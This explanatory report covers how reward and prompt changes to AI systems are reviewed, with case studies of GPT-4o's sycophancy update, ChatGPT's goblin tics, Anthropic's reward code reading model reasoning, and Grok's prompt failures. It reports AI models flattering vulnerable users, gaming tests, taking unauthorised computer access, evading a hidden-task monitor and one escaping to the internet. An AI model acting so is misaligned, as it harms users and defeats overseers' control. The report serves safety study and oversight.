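There is some evidence for and against outside approval, but none of it is about objective functions. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reports on surveys of thousands of people who work with software. Teams that needed approval from a manager or board outside the team released changes more slowly and took longer to recover from failures, but their changes failed no less often. This supports the case against heavy approval, but the respondents mostly worked on ordinary commercial software, where a failure means a website going down. Organisations may also require outside approval for systems that were already fragile, which would hide any benefit of approval.

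FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) analysed 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Software failures caused 242 of them, and in 192 of those (79%), a change made after the product first went on sale had introduced the defect. An authority that examined only the original software would therefore have missed most of the faults that led to software recalls. The 79% figure does not measure how risky a typical change was, because it leaves out the harmless or beneficial changes manufacturers made in the same years. Many of the 192 faulty changes had presumably gone through some form of change control.

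Plans approved in advance answer part of the objection, because the slow review happens before anyone needs the change. Suppose an authority had approved a plan that lets the driving weight w move between 50 and 60, provided the car still waits in every test scene where the approved version waits behind a cyclist. The developer tries 55, but the car passes a cyclist, so she cannot release it. She then tries 57, which meets the condition but leaves the car stuck behind vans. No single value works, because the car passes the van only below 52 and waits behind the cyclist only above about 56.7. She needs separate weights for cyclists and vans. With 60 for cyclists and 50 for vans, the penalty behind the cyclist is 20 for waiting and 21 for passing, so the car waits. Behind the van, the penalty is 30 for waiting and 29 for passing, so the car passes. This change adds a term to the formula and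 falls outside the plan, so it goes to the authority. The tests take her an afternoon, and the authority has to review only the edit that changes how the car distinguishes people from objects.

The plan worked because its test scenes included cyclists. If the authority had approved a plan whose five hundred scenes showed only parked vans, the developer could have gone straight to 50 with official permission. There seem to be no published figures on whether devices with such plans cause more or less harm than devices without them.

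Plans are also of little use against a fault that nobody foresaw, which is where delay would do the most damage. A company often has a quicker option than new software, such as restoring the previous version or restricting where the system operates. Waymo took its cars off freeways while its engineers were still looking for the cause of the construction-zone fault. A rule could let companies take such steps immediately and still require a wait before they release the new software that follows. FDA's questions for manufacturers include whether the plan has criteria for rolling back an update. The exemption would need limits because these steps can also remove protection, as happened when Tesla switched off emergency braking to stop false alarms.

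## Changes to reward signals at language-model companies, 2025–2026

Companies that train language models write their own procedures for reviewing changes to rewards, and outsiders mostly learn how these work when a company explains a failure. OpenAI has published two such explanations, one after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and one after its models began to mention goblins. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported an error in its reward code. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, went wrong because of changes to its instructions, not its reward, but xAI said one of those changes bypassed review.

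### How several signals combine

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's responses to each prompt with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, but it does not give the weights.

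Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job and open a café. The model writes a candid reply saying that the rent is higher than the likely takings, and a flattering reply calling the plan inspired. The primary signal measures the quality of the advice and scores the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. A second signal predicts whether the user will click thumbs-up and scores the candid reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. These figures are invented. The weights on the two signals always add up to 1.

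| Reward | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal alone | 0.80 | 0.60 | candid |
| Thumbs signal added, weight 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | candid |
| Thumbs signal added, weight 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 | flattering |

In the last row, the primary signal still scores the candid reply 0.2 higher, but its weight of 0.7 reduces that advantage to 0.14. The thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher, which adds 0.15 after weighting. The flattering reply therefore receives the higher total reward, although nobody edited the primary signal. If the primary signal kept a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal were added on top, the flattering reply would still score higher at any thumbs weight above 0.4.

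### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small training changes separately, combine them in one model and evaluate that model for launch. The April update included changes to how OpenAI used feedback from users, to ChatGPT's memory and to the freshness of the data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

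Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy is the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The café example shows how this can happen. With a thumbs weight of 0.2, the candid reply wins by 0.72 to 0.66. Suppose a second change raises the primary signal's score for the flattering reply from 0.6 to 0.7. Without the thumbs signal, the candid reply still wins, by 0.80 to 0.70. Engineers who tested each change separately would therefore have approved both, but with both in place the flattering reply wins by 0.74 to 0.72.

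OpenAI did test the combined model, in four ways.

| Check | What it covered | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No warning that stopped the launch; no test measured sycophancy |
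| Expert testing | Staff who talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test | A small number of users try the new model, and OpenAI compares their ratings and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI launched the update because of users' response and later described the decision as "the wrong call". Its published principles for model behaviour already prohibited sycophancy, but none of the tests before launch measured it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

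The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three of them said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never became a formal finding. In either case, the people who decided on the launch had a warning from staff but relied on the favourable A/B test result.

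The A/B test was poor evidence against the testers' doubts because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward signal. Training had pushed the model towards replies that users would approve of, so their approval in the test mainly showed that the training had worked and could not show whether the advice was good. Four employees said that users of HH were also more likely to come back each day, but people may return to a flattering chatbot for the same reason they click thumbs-up.

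The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users quickly complained about the flattery. When one mockingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". One of the more worrying reports, cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), came from a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT congratulated them for speaking their truth. These are users' own reports, and they do not show how often such replies occurred.

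By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

How much the thumbs signal contributed is uncertain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams attributed the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked, while OpenAI itself blamed several changes. Georgetown Law also quotes an OpenAI model designer who said that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal would help settle the question, but OpenAI has not reported doing this.

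Whatever caused the fault, the changes had been reviewed before launch. The automated tests missed the fault. Some human reviewers noticed it, but under the review procedure their judgement could not stop the launch.

### Restoring a version with the same fault

OpenAI's rollback was only a partial remedy, though returning to the previous version is usually the safest quick response to a bad update. The company restored a version from late March, known as GG. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that included GG. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

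A sycophancy test that compared each version only with the one before could have passed a new model that was as flattering as GG, because small increases in flattery can add up over several updates, as the patient monitor's small losses did.

### Which reforms followed

OpenAI made its promises in two statements, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer explanation of 2 May.

| Promise | What followed |
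|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Carried out by August 2025 |
| Test more kinds of behaviour | Partly carried out in October 2025 |
| Let users choose among several personalities | Carried out in 2025 |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch, even when A/B tests look good | Not established |
| Add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try some models early | Not established |
| Announce small updates and explain their known limitations | Not established |

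OpenAI's promise to let behaviour problems block a launch addresses the April decision most directly. It is also the hardest to check from outside, because a company does not have to announce a release it decided against. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its remedies and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

The evidence for the sycophancy test is much better. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model that replaced GPT-4o in August, reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free ChatGPT users and 75% less common among paying users.

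OpenAI lowered GPT-5's measured sycophancy partly by using a sycophancy score as another reward signal. It thus addressed a problem caused by one added signal by adding another, which also dilutes the rest. Training on this score also makes the test result harder to interpret. If the program that scored sycophancy in training resembles the one used in the test, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the flattery that program detects while still producing subtler flattery. The figures from real users reduce this concern only if OpenAI measured them differently, and it does not explain how it measured them.

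In October, OpenAI added tests for two problems closer to those reported in April. One test checks replies to people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the other looks for replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default model of 15 August with an update of 3 October, which OpenAI prepared with help from more than 170 mental health experts.

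| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health: replies within OpenAI's policy | 27% | 93% |
| Emotional reliance: replies within OpenAI's policy | 51% | 98% |
| Factual questions: correct answers | 46% | 44% |
| Factual questions: false answers | 49% | 52% |

The first two tests use difficult cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the 27% result does not represent ordinary conversations. But OpenAI released the August model to the public before these tests existed and ran them on it afterwards. The company has since added both to its standard safety testing for new models, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*.

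The two-point loss on factual questions may be due to chance, since it is close to the variation expected on a test of about 4,000 questions. Regression tests are still meant to catch this kind of side effect, because developers trying to improve replies to people in distress would not expect to affect general knowledge.

The commercial reason for the April decision remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer model was not connecting with users. One goal in the accompanying memo was to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

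### Health and crisis advice

Some uses of ChatGPT are safety-critical, even if most are not. Someone who asks it whether to stop taking a medicine is using it for a decision that could injure them, as a patient does with software that recommends insulin doses. OpenAI lists health among the most common uses of ChatGPT, and after the April update it acknowledged that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In the strict engineering sense, ChatGPT is no more safety-critical than Facebook's news feed, and a person decides what to do with each reply.

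Rare failures matter because ChatGPT has so many users. OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. That is about 560,000 of the 800 million people who use ChatGPT each week, but only about seven people in an A/B test with 10,000 randomly chosen users. If a new version agreed with their delusions, some of the seven might well rate it highly, and the average for the other 9,993 would hide any harm.

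Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, before the faulty update, and died by suicide in April. His parents have sued OpenAI. The update was in use for only a few days, while the reported crises span the spring and summer, so it cannot account for most of them. The cases show that people in danger were taking the model's replies seriously, but not how many of them would have had a crisis anyway.

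OpenAI's earlier research is a reason for caution about treating daily use as a sign of success. With the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the company followed 981 people who used ChatGPT every day for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study does not prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. But a company that counts frequent visits in a version's favour will also be counting visits from users who are doing badly.

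OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* claims that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the charity Common Sense Media, also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and says it has since made them more reliable. A review that scores one reply at a time would be unlikely to find this weakness.

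### The goblins

One of the 2025 reforms, letting users choose a personality for ChatGPT, led to the next fault. OpenAI had to train its models to adopt each personality, and for one called "Nerdy" it used a reward signal meant to encourage a playful style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how this signal led the models to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

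In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI first noticed that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming, and OpenAI investigated no further. When GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures much more often a few months later, OpenAI looked at which users were receiving these mentions. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

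The reward was not the only possible cause, since the system prompt for Nerdy also asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the world's strangeness. OpenAI therefore compared responses to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy signal gave higher scores to the responses with those words. This percentage does not measure the strength of the preference, but even a small preference can matter because training applies it repeatedly.

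The reward signal scored only responses written under the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins also increased in other responses. A language model uses the same parameters for every personality, so training that makes "goblin" more likely under the Nerdy prompt can also make it more likely without that prompt. OpenAI tracked both settings during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if mentions doubled from 40 to 80 per thousand Nerdy responses, they might also double from 1 to 2 per thousand other responses.

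The habit also spread through training data, in a loop:

1. The reward favours playful responses, some of which mention goblins.
2. The model learns to mention goblins more often.
3. OpenAI uses some of the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. A model trained on those examples learns to mention goblins by imitation, with no reward for doing so.
5. That model's responses can become examples in their turn.

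OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, but that most mentions of frogs were justified.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less often. It also removed the reward signal from training and filtered examples with creature words out of the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality to the public with GPT-5.5, yet the model still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. For Codex, its programming assistant, OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to avoid mentioning them. The company does not say whether GPT-5.5 was trained on the Nerdy signal for a time, so it is unclear how much of the behavior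 came from the reward and how much from the examples.

Removing a reward signal does not change models that have already been trained, and the text they generated stays in the datasets used to train later models. An impact analysis would have to list every dataset that includes responses from a model trained on the signal. This is possible only if the company has recorded where each example came from.

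The goblin references did no harm beyond annoying some people, and they were unusually easy to trace because anyone can search for a rare word. If a reward for a reassuring personality had slightly favoured replies that tell people not to worry about their symptoms, that preference could have spread to other personalities and later models in the same way. No single word would have revealed it, so someone would have had to compare the medical advice of successive versions to notice that it was becoming less cautious.

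### Reward code that could read the model's reasoning

Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers at Anthropic check this text for signs that a model is cheating on a task or hiding something. These checks become less reliable if training has rewarded reasoning that looks good, so Anthropic tries to prevent the code that computes the reward from accessing the reasoning. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that this failed during the training of Claude Mythos Preview.

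A technical error gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, doing office work, and solving some science and mathematics problems. In some cases, the reward came from a preference model, which scores text by how much people would like it. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

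Suppose a language model has to repair a program and, in two attempts, writes the same code, which passes the tests without solving the problem. The model admits this in its reasoning in the first attempt but not in the second. A preference model given only the code scores both attempts the same. One that is also given the reasoning may score the first attempt lower, and training would then teach the language model to leave out the admission and keep writing the bad code.

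Anthropic does not know whether anything like this happened, but thinks the error could plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets. In a test where a model has to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing, attempts with long written reasoning succeeded 3.8% of the time, up from about 0% for earlier models. A more capable model might improve at this without any such error, so the result does not establish that the error caused the increase. Anthropic judged the overall risk very low but higher than for its previous models. It wrote that the errors it had found in its processes reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient" for more capable models.

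Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is harsher. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.) It points out that a separate technical error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning, in far fewer episodes, and argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after discovering that error. The repetition supports the criticism, as does the number of models the later error affected before anyone noticed. However, outsiders know about these errors largely because Anthropic published them, so the errors don't justify ranking it below companies that publish less.

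Engineers could have found the fault before training by giving the reward code two attempts with the same final answer but different reasoning. Any difference between the scores would have shown that the code was reading something it should not. This test requires no judgement about what good behaviour looks like, and neither does the two-sentence check that would have caught the reversed sign in GPT-2's training. Anthropic inspects its training tasks in advance for faulty rewards and has found many problems this way, but it has not measured how many it misses.

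### When a model learns to exploit its reward

The spread of the goblins raises a more serious question about models that learn to cheat during training. A model that gets a high score by tampering with a test may have learned to get around obstacles in general, not only in that task.

Anthropic has deliberately tried to produce harmful generalisation in experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 models. It reports that its researchers created misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, but did not find that small changes to its normal training readily produced a model with subtle or consistent harmful aims. Anthropic warns that this result may not apply to Mythos Preview, which is much more capable than the models in those experiments.

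During training, monitoring showed that Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself more access to the computer it was working on when something blocked its way. Anthropic's staff saw related behaviour when they began using the model in their own work. Anthropic had noticed the model exploiting rewards in training but had not known how this would carry over to real use. The company thinks rewards for similar behaviour may have contributed, but attributes the behaviour mainly to accidental generalisation from other training.

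Anthropic responded by adding training tasks that penalise the model for taking unauthorised access or destroying things to get past an obstacle. These tasks offer no reward for finishing the work. If they did, a model that broke the rules undetected would still earn the reward, so training could favour better concealment. Anthropic also made the tasks different from its tests, so that a better test score would be less likely to reflect practice on similar tasks. These precautions address side effects of changing the objective before anyone has observed them, which OpenAI failed to do with the thumbs signal.

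### Grok's instructions

xAI changed instructions rather than rewards, so its two failures in 2025 did not involve objective edits. They are still useful for comparison, because xAI admitted that the first change had bypassed its review process and identified the instructions that caused the second failure.

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. According to a company statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said its review process for such changes "was circumvented in this incident". The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees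 could not change them without review, and have a team monitor the replies around the clock.

By xAI's account, the change bypassed review. The company did not say who made it or how that person avoided review, and nobody outside xAI has confirmed the account. Grok generated replies blaming a rogue employee, but a chatbot's output is not evidence of what happened inside the company. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, so the review process had apparently failed before.

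The second failure came on 8 July, less than two months after the promises, when Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that an update to another part of the software had brought discarded instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. on 7 July (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). They stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the chatbot.

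xAI then experimented with the instructions to find which lines were responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". The second line is harmless under a post about gardening. Under a post by an extremist, it tells the model to write like one. A reviewer who read the three lines without trying them on hateful posts might have passed them all.

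Because these lines were instructions rather than a reward, they changed Grok's replies as soon as the update took effect. OpenAI regards system prompts as easier to modify than training but more limited in their effect on a model. In Grok's case, that effect was still enough to make a public chatbot produce Nazi propaganda.

The safeguards xAI promised in May focused on people who edit the prompt. The July change came from an update to the surrounding code, and xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed it. An engineer who checked that update for programming errors might have found none, because the software could have worked correctly while loading the wrong text. To catch the fault before release, the engineer would have needed to read the complete instructions the updated system sent to the model, or run the system on a few hostile posts and read the replies.

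## Methods for checking a reward change before release, 2021–2026

Before releasing a reward change, a developer can record the change and the reason for it, ask someone else to approve it, and test its effects. Since 2021, researchers have proposed tools for these steps, and some researchers have tried to reduce how much of a reward people set by hand. Most of the evidence comes from small studies in games and simulators, so nobody knows how many faults these methods would catch at a company.

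### Reward Reports

A file of weights seldom records why anyone chose them. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed recording those reasons in a Reward Report, a document with six sections. It describes what a system optimises and what its designers expect to happen, and they add to it while the system is in use. The last column of the table shows what the developer with the parked van might write about cutting w, the weight on driving close to things, from 60 to 50.

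| Section | What it records | Possible entry for the weight |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and when the reward is in use | Software version and release date |
| Optimization intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, other measures to watch, known failures | Stop getting stuck behind vans; also watch the gap left for cyclists |
| Institutional interface | Who has a stake in the system, and how they can object | Cyclists, other drivers, the city |
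| Implementation | The formula, how the designers scaled its terms, where the data come from | Chosen by watching the car approach vans |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after release, and how far to trust them | Tested with vans only |
| System maintenance | When to revisit the report, and a log of changes | Revisit if a car passes within a metre of a cyclist |

A Reward Report doesn't test anything, but a colleague who read "tested with vans only" would know what to test next.

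The designers reopen the report on a regular schedule and whenever an update trigger occurs. Triggers are events they name in advance, such as a safety measure leaving its permitted range. Unlike the legal triggers for reviewing a change, these are voluntary, but they can cover more than edits to the formula, such as "larger network" or "new city". A "larger network" trigger would have prompted a review of the reward under which Pan and colleagues' larger networks learned to park on the ramp.

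The most detailed example in the paper imagines that California's transport department, Caltrans, uses a trained policy to smooth traffic at a freeway exit in Oakland. The policy recommends speeds and lanes to automated cars near the exit. Its reward at each time step is:

r = v\* − |v\* − v| − α Σ max(1 − hᵢ, 0)

Here v is the speed of the traffic, v\* is the desired speed of 25 m/s, and hᵢ is the time gap in seconds between automated car i and the vehicle in front. The weight α is 0.1. A car that follows half a second too closely therefore lowers the reward by 0.05 points, while a 1 m/s drop in traffic speed lowers it by 1 point. An extra 1 m/s of speed would offset the penalty for twenty cars each following half a second too closely. The report states that the parties agreed on the parameters, but it contains no calculation of this kind, so a team can fill in every section and still overlook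 such a trade-off.

The change log works better. In the fictional entry for February 2021, the policy performs worse on the road than in simulation, so the team lengthens the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres and retrains. In April, officials notice that the policy is holding back diesel vehicles. They start measuring diesel traffic but leave the reward unchanged because accidents and drivers' complaints have not increased. In June, residents complain about diesel vehicles on nearby streets, and officials use the log to trace the problem to the policy. None of these entries changes the reward formula, so a review of formula edits alone would have missed them all. Because Gilbert and colleagues invented the events, the example shows how a log could help but is not evidence that one has.

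Another example report covers the real history of MovieLens, a film recommender at the University of Minnesota. The system ranked films by predicted rating alone until version 4.0 (2014), which also gave popularity a weight of 0.1. This is the only change to the reward formula that the report describes. The report mentions it in the section on intent, but the log entry for version 4.0 leaves it out and lists other changes, such as a new way to enter ratings. A program that compares the formulas of successive versions could prevent such omissions.

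The researchers wrote the example Reward Reports themselves, with help from Meta's staff on the one about the company's chatbot BlenderBot 3. That report records that Meta had not disclosed how often it would retrain the chatbot. It is unclear whether any company has adopted Reward Reports for its own products, though a company could keep them without publishing them.

### Version history and a second approver

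Software teams already have tools that store every version of a file with its author, date and stated reason, and that block a release until a second person approves it. A company that keeps its reward weights in a separate file can apply the same rule to that file, so that the developer can no longer send new weights to the fleet on her own. The rule would also have made it harder for someone at xAI to make the 3:15 a.m. change to Grok's prompt.

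An insider with administrator access could switch the rule off, make the edit and delete the record. A tamper-evident log makes the deletion detectable. Each entry includes a hash, a short code that a program computes from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes "50" to "60" in an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The insider could recompute all the later hashes, so the company has to send the latest hash regularly to someone the insider doesn't control, such as an outside auditor. The log doesn't prevent the edit, and it reveals tampering only if someone checks it.

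Approval also has to cover the version that is running. A car can hash the weights it has loaded and disable self-driving if the hash is not on the approved list. A similar check on Grok's full instructions might have prevented the July 2025 failure, when an update restored discarded instructions.

These measures work against unreviewed edits, but not against a poor review, which the log will accurately record as an approval.

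### Safety cases for training runs

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases in terms of deployment, much as UL 4600 does for driverless vehicles. But an AI agent can do harm before deployment if it escapes the environment where its developers train or test it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training and fine-tuning as development.

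In September 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for safety cases for training runs, just after it stopped training its most capable models because a research model had exploited a misconfiguration to reach the internet. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company resumed on 1 October with additional safeguards. Later that month, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure that the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented it.

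In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI divides a model's development into three stages: research in sealed-off environments, use by employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

Safety cases could help with reward changes if they include claims about the reward. For example, a team could claim that its reward code cannot read the model's reasoning, support this with the test that would have caught Anthropic's error, and repeat the test after every edit to the code. The case would help less if the team reopened it only between stages, because reviewers would not see an edit made during the research stage until later, when it was mixed with all the others, as happened to OpenAI's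 reviewers with the GPT-4o update.

### Searching for situations where a reward fails

Designers usually discover that a reward is wrong when the system behaves badly in an unusual situation. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a method meant to find such errors during development. Like inverse reward design, it treats the written reward as uncertain evidence of what the designer wants. It then looks for situations where the current reward is likely to need revision and shows them to the designer. In a simplified driving simulation, this improved the car's behaviour in new environments more quickly.

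In the van example, a weight of 50 left it unclear how the developer wanted the car to treat cyclists. The program therefore generates a scene with a cyclist and shows the developer the car passing the cyclist. If only one recorded scene in a thousand had a cyclist in that position, she would have to watch a thousand scenes on average to find one by chance.

Like inverse reward design, the search needs the right candidate rewards, and it can't generate a cyclist if its simulator doesn't include any. The designer also has to recognise bad behaviour, which is difficult for faults such as the scratching robot's excessive force.

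### The trajectory alignment coefficient

A developer can also check a reward formula before training anything, by comparing its rankings with a person's. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* uses pairs of trajectories, which are recordings of what a system did. A person chooses the better trajectory in each pair, and the reward function ranks the same pair by total discounted reward. The coefficient measures how well they agree:

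σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person's judgement agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y counts the pairs tied only in the person's judgement. The score is 1 if the two agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Without ties, it is (P − Q)/(P + Q).

Suppose an expert compares two pairs, and thinks that the car should pass the parked van but wait behind the cyclist.

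| Weight on driving close | Ranking for the van | Ranking for the cyclist | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | wrong | right | 0 |
| 55 | wrong | wrong | −1 |
| 50 | right | wrong | 0 |
| 60 for cyclists, 50 for vans | right | right | 1 |

The value of 55 gives the wrong result in both cases, although it looks like a compromise. At exactly 52, passing the van and waiting behind it yield the same reward, so P is 0, Q is 1 and X is 1, and the score is −0.71.

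The score depends on which pairs the expert sees. If five hundred pairs involve vans and two involve cyclists, a weight of 50 scores 0.99 even though it gets both cyclist pairs wrong. Scoring each kind of situation separately would reveal this error.

Even a perfect score covers only the recorded trajectories, and training can produce others. If an expert had compared only straight bicycle rides with falls near the start, Randløv and Alstrøm's first reward would have ranked every pair correctly, but the trained bicycle would still have ridden in circles.

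To test whether the alignment score helps people, the researchers asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated Moon landing. One of the researchers had judged 148 pairs of video clips, and each participant received 15 of those pairs with the preferred clip marked. All participants could see the total reward their current weights gave each clip, and six could also see the alignment score. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward and tested them in 125 landings.

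| Group | Participants | Average share of successful landings | Average number of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the score | 6 | 0.63 | 44 |
| Without the score | 5 | 0.20 | 50 |

The participants with the score also reported a 30% lower workload. The difference in landings was statistically significant in a one-sided test, but the sample was very small. The five people without the score had an average landing rate of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20, the largest possible for that average and group size. One person's reward must therefore have landed the craft almost every time, while the other four people's rewards almost never did. If one more person's reward had worked as well, the average would have doubled to 0.40. The study gives a reason to try the score but is too small to establish how much it helps.

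### Rewards written by language models

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rewards for a realistic racing game. They gave the model a deliberately vague instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They compared the results with GT Sophy, an agent that can beat top human players and has a reward that experts refined over a long time.

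The process had four rounds. In each, the language model wrote ten reward functions, and a program used a version of the alignment coefficient to select the five that agreed best with earlier preferences. The researchers trained an agent on each of the five, and a second model picked the best agent from video and driving data. One of the researchers then described that agent's faults, and the language model used the comments in the next round. The team ran the whole process ten times and also tried two simpler versions.

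| Version | Final agents with acceptable driving | Final agents that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, comments from a person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, comments from a person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Driving counted as acceptable if the agent spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. The researchers included time off the track because they had seen some agents take illegal shortcuts. A few written comments from a person changed the driving from mostly unacceptable to mostly acceptable. Ten runs are too few to distinguish 10 from 8 with confidence, but the drop from 10 to 3 is unlikely to be due to chance.

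The other checks in the process were weaker. The second model agreed with human judges on 74% of pairs, close to the judges' 79% agreement with one another, but on only 63% when it was given video alone. The alignment filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 preferences to predict reliably which rewards would work, and each run collected at most 40. The process also chose among agents after only a fifth of the full training, although some rewards fail only in longer runs.

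The language model still had to choose weights by trial and error. When Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights of its other reward functions to match those of its best one, the results became nearly identical, so the functions had differed mainly in their weights. They consider better tuning of these weights an open problem.

### Rewards learned from preferences

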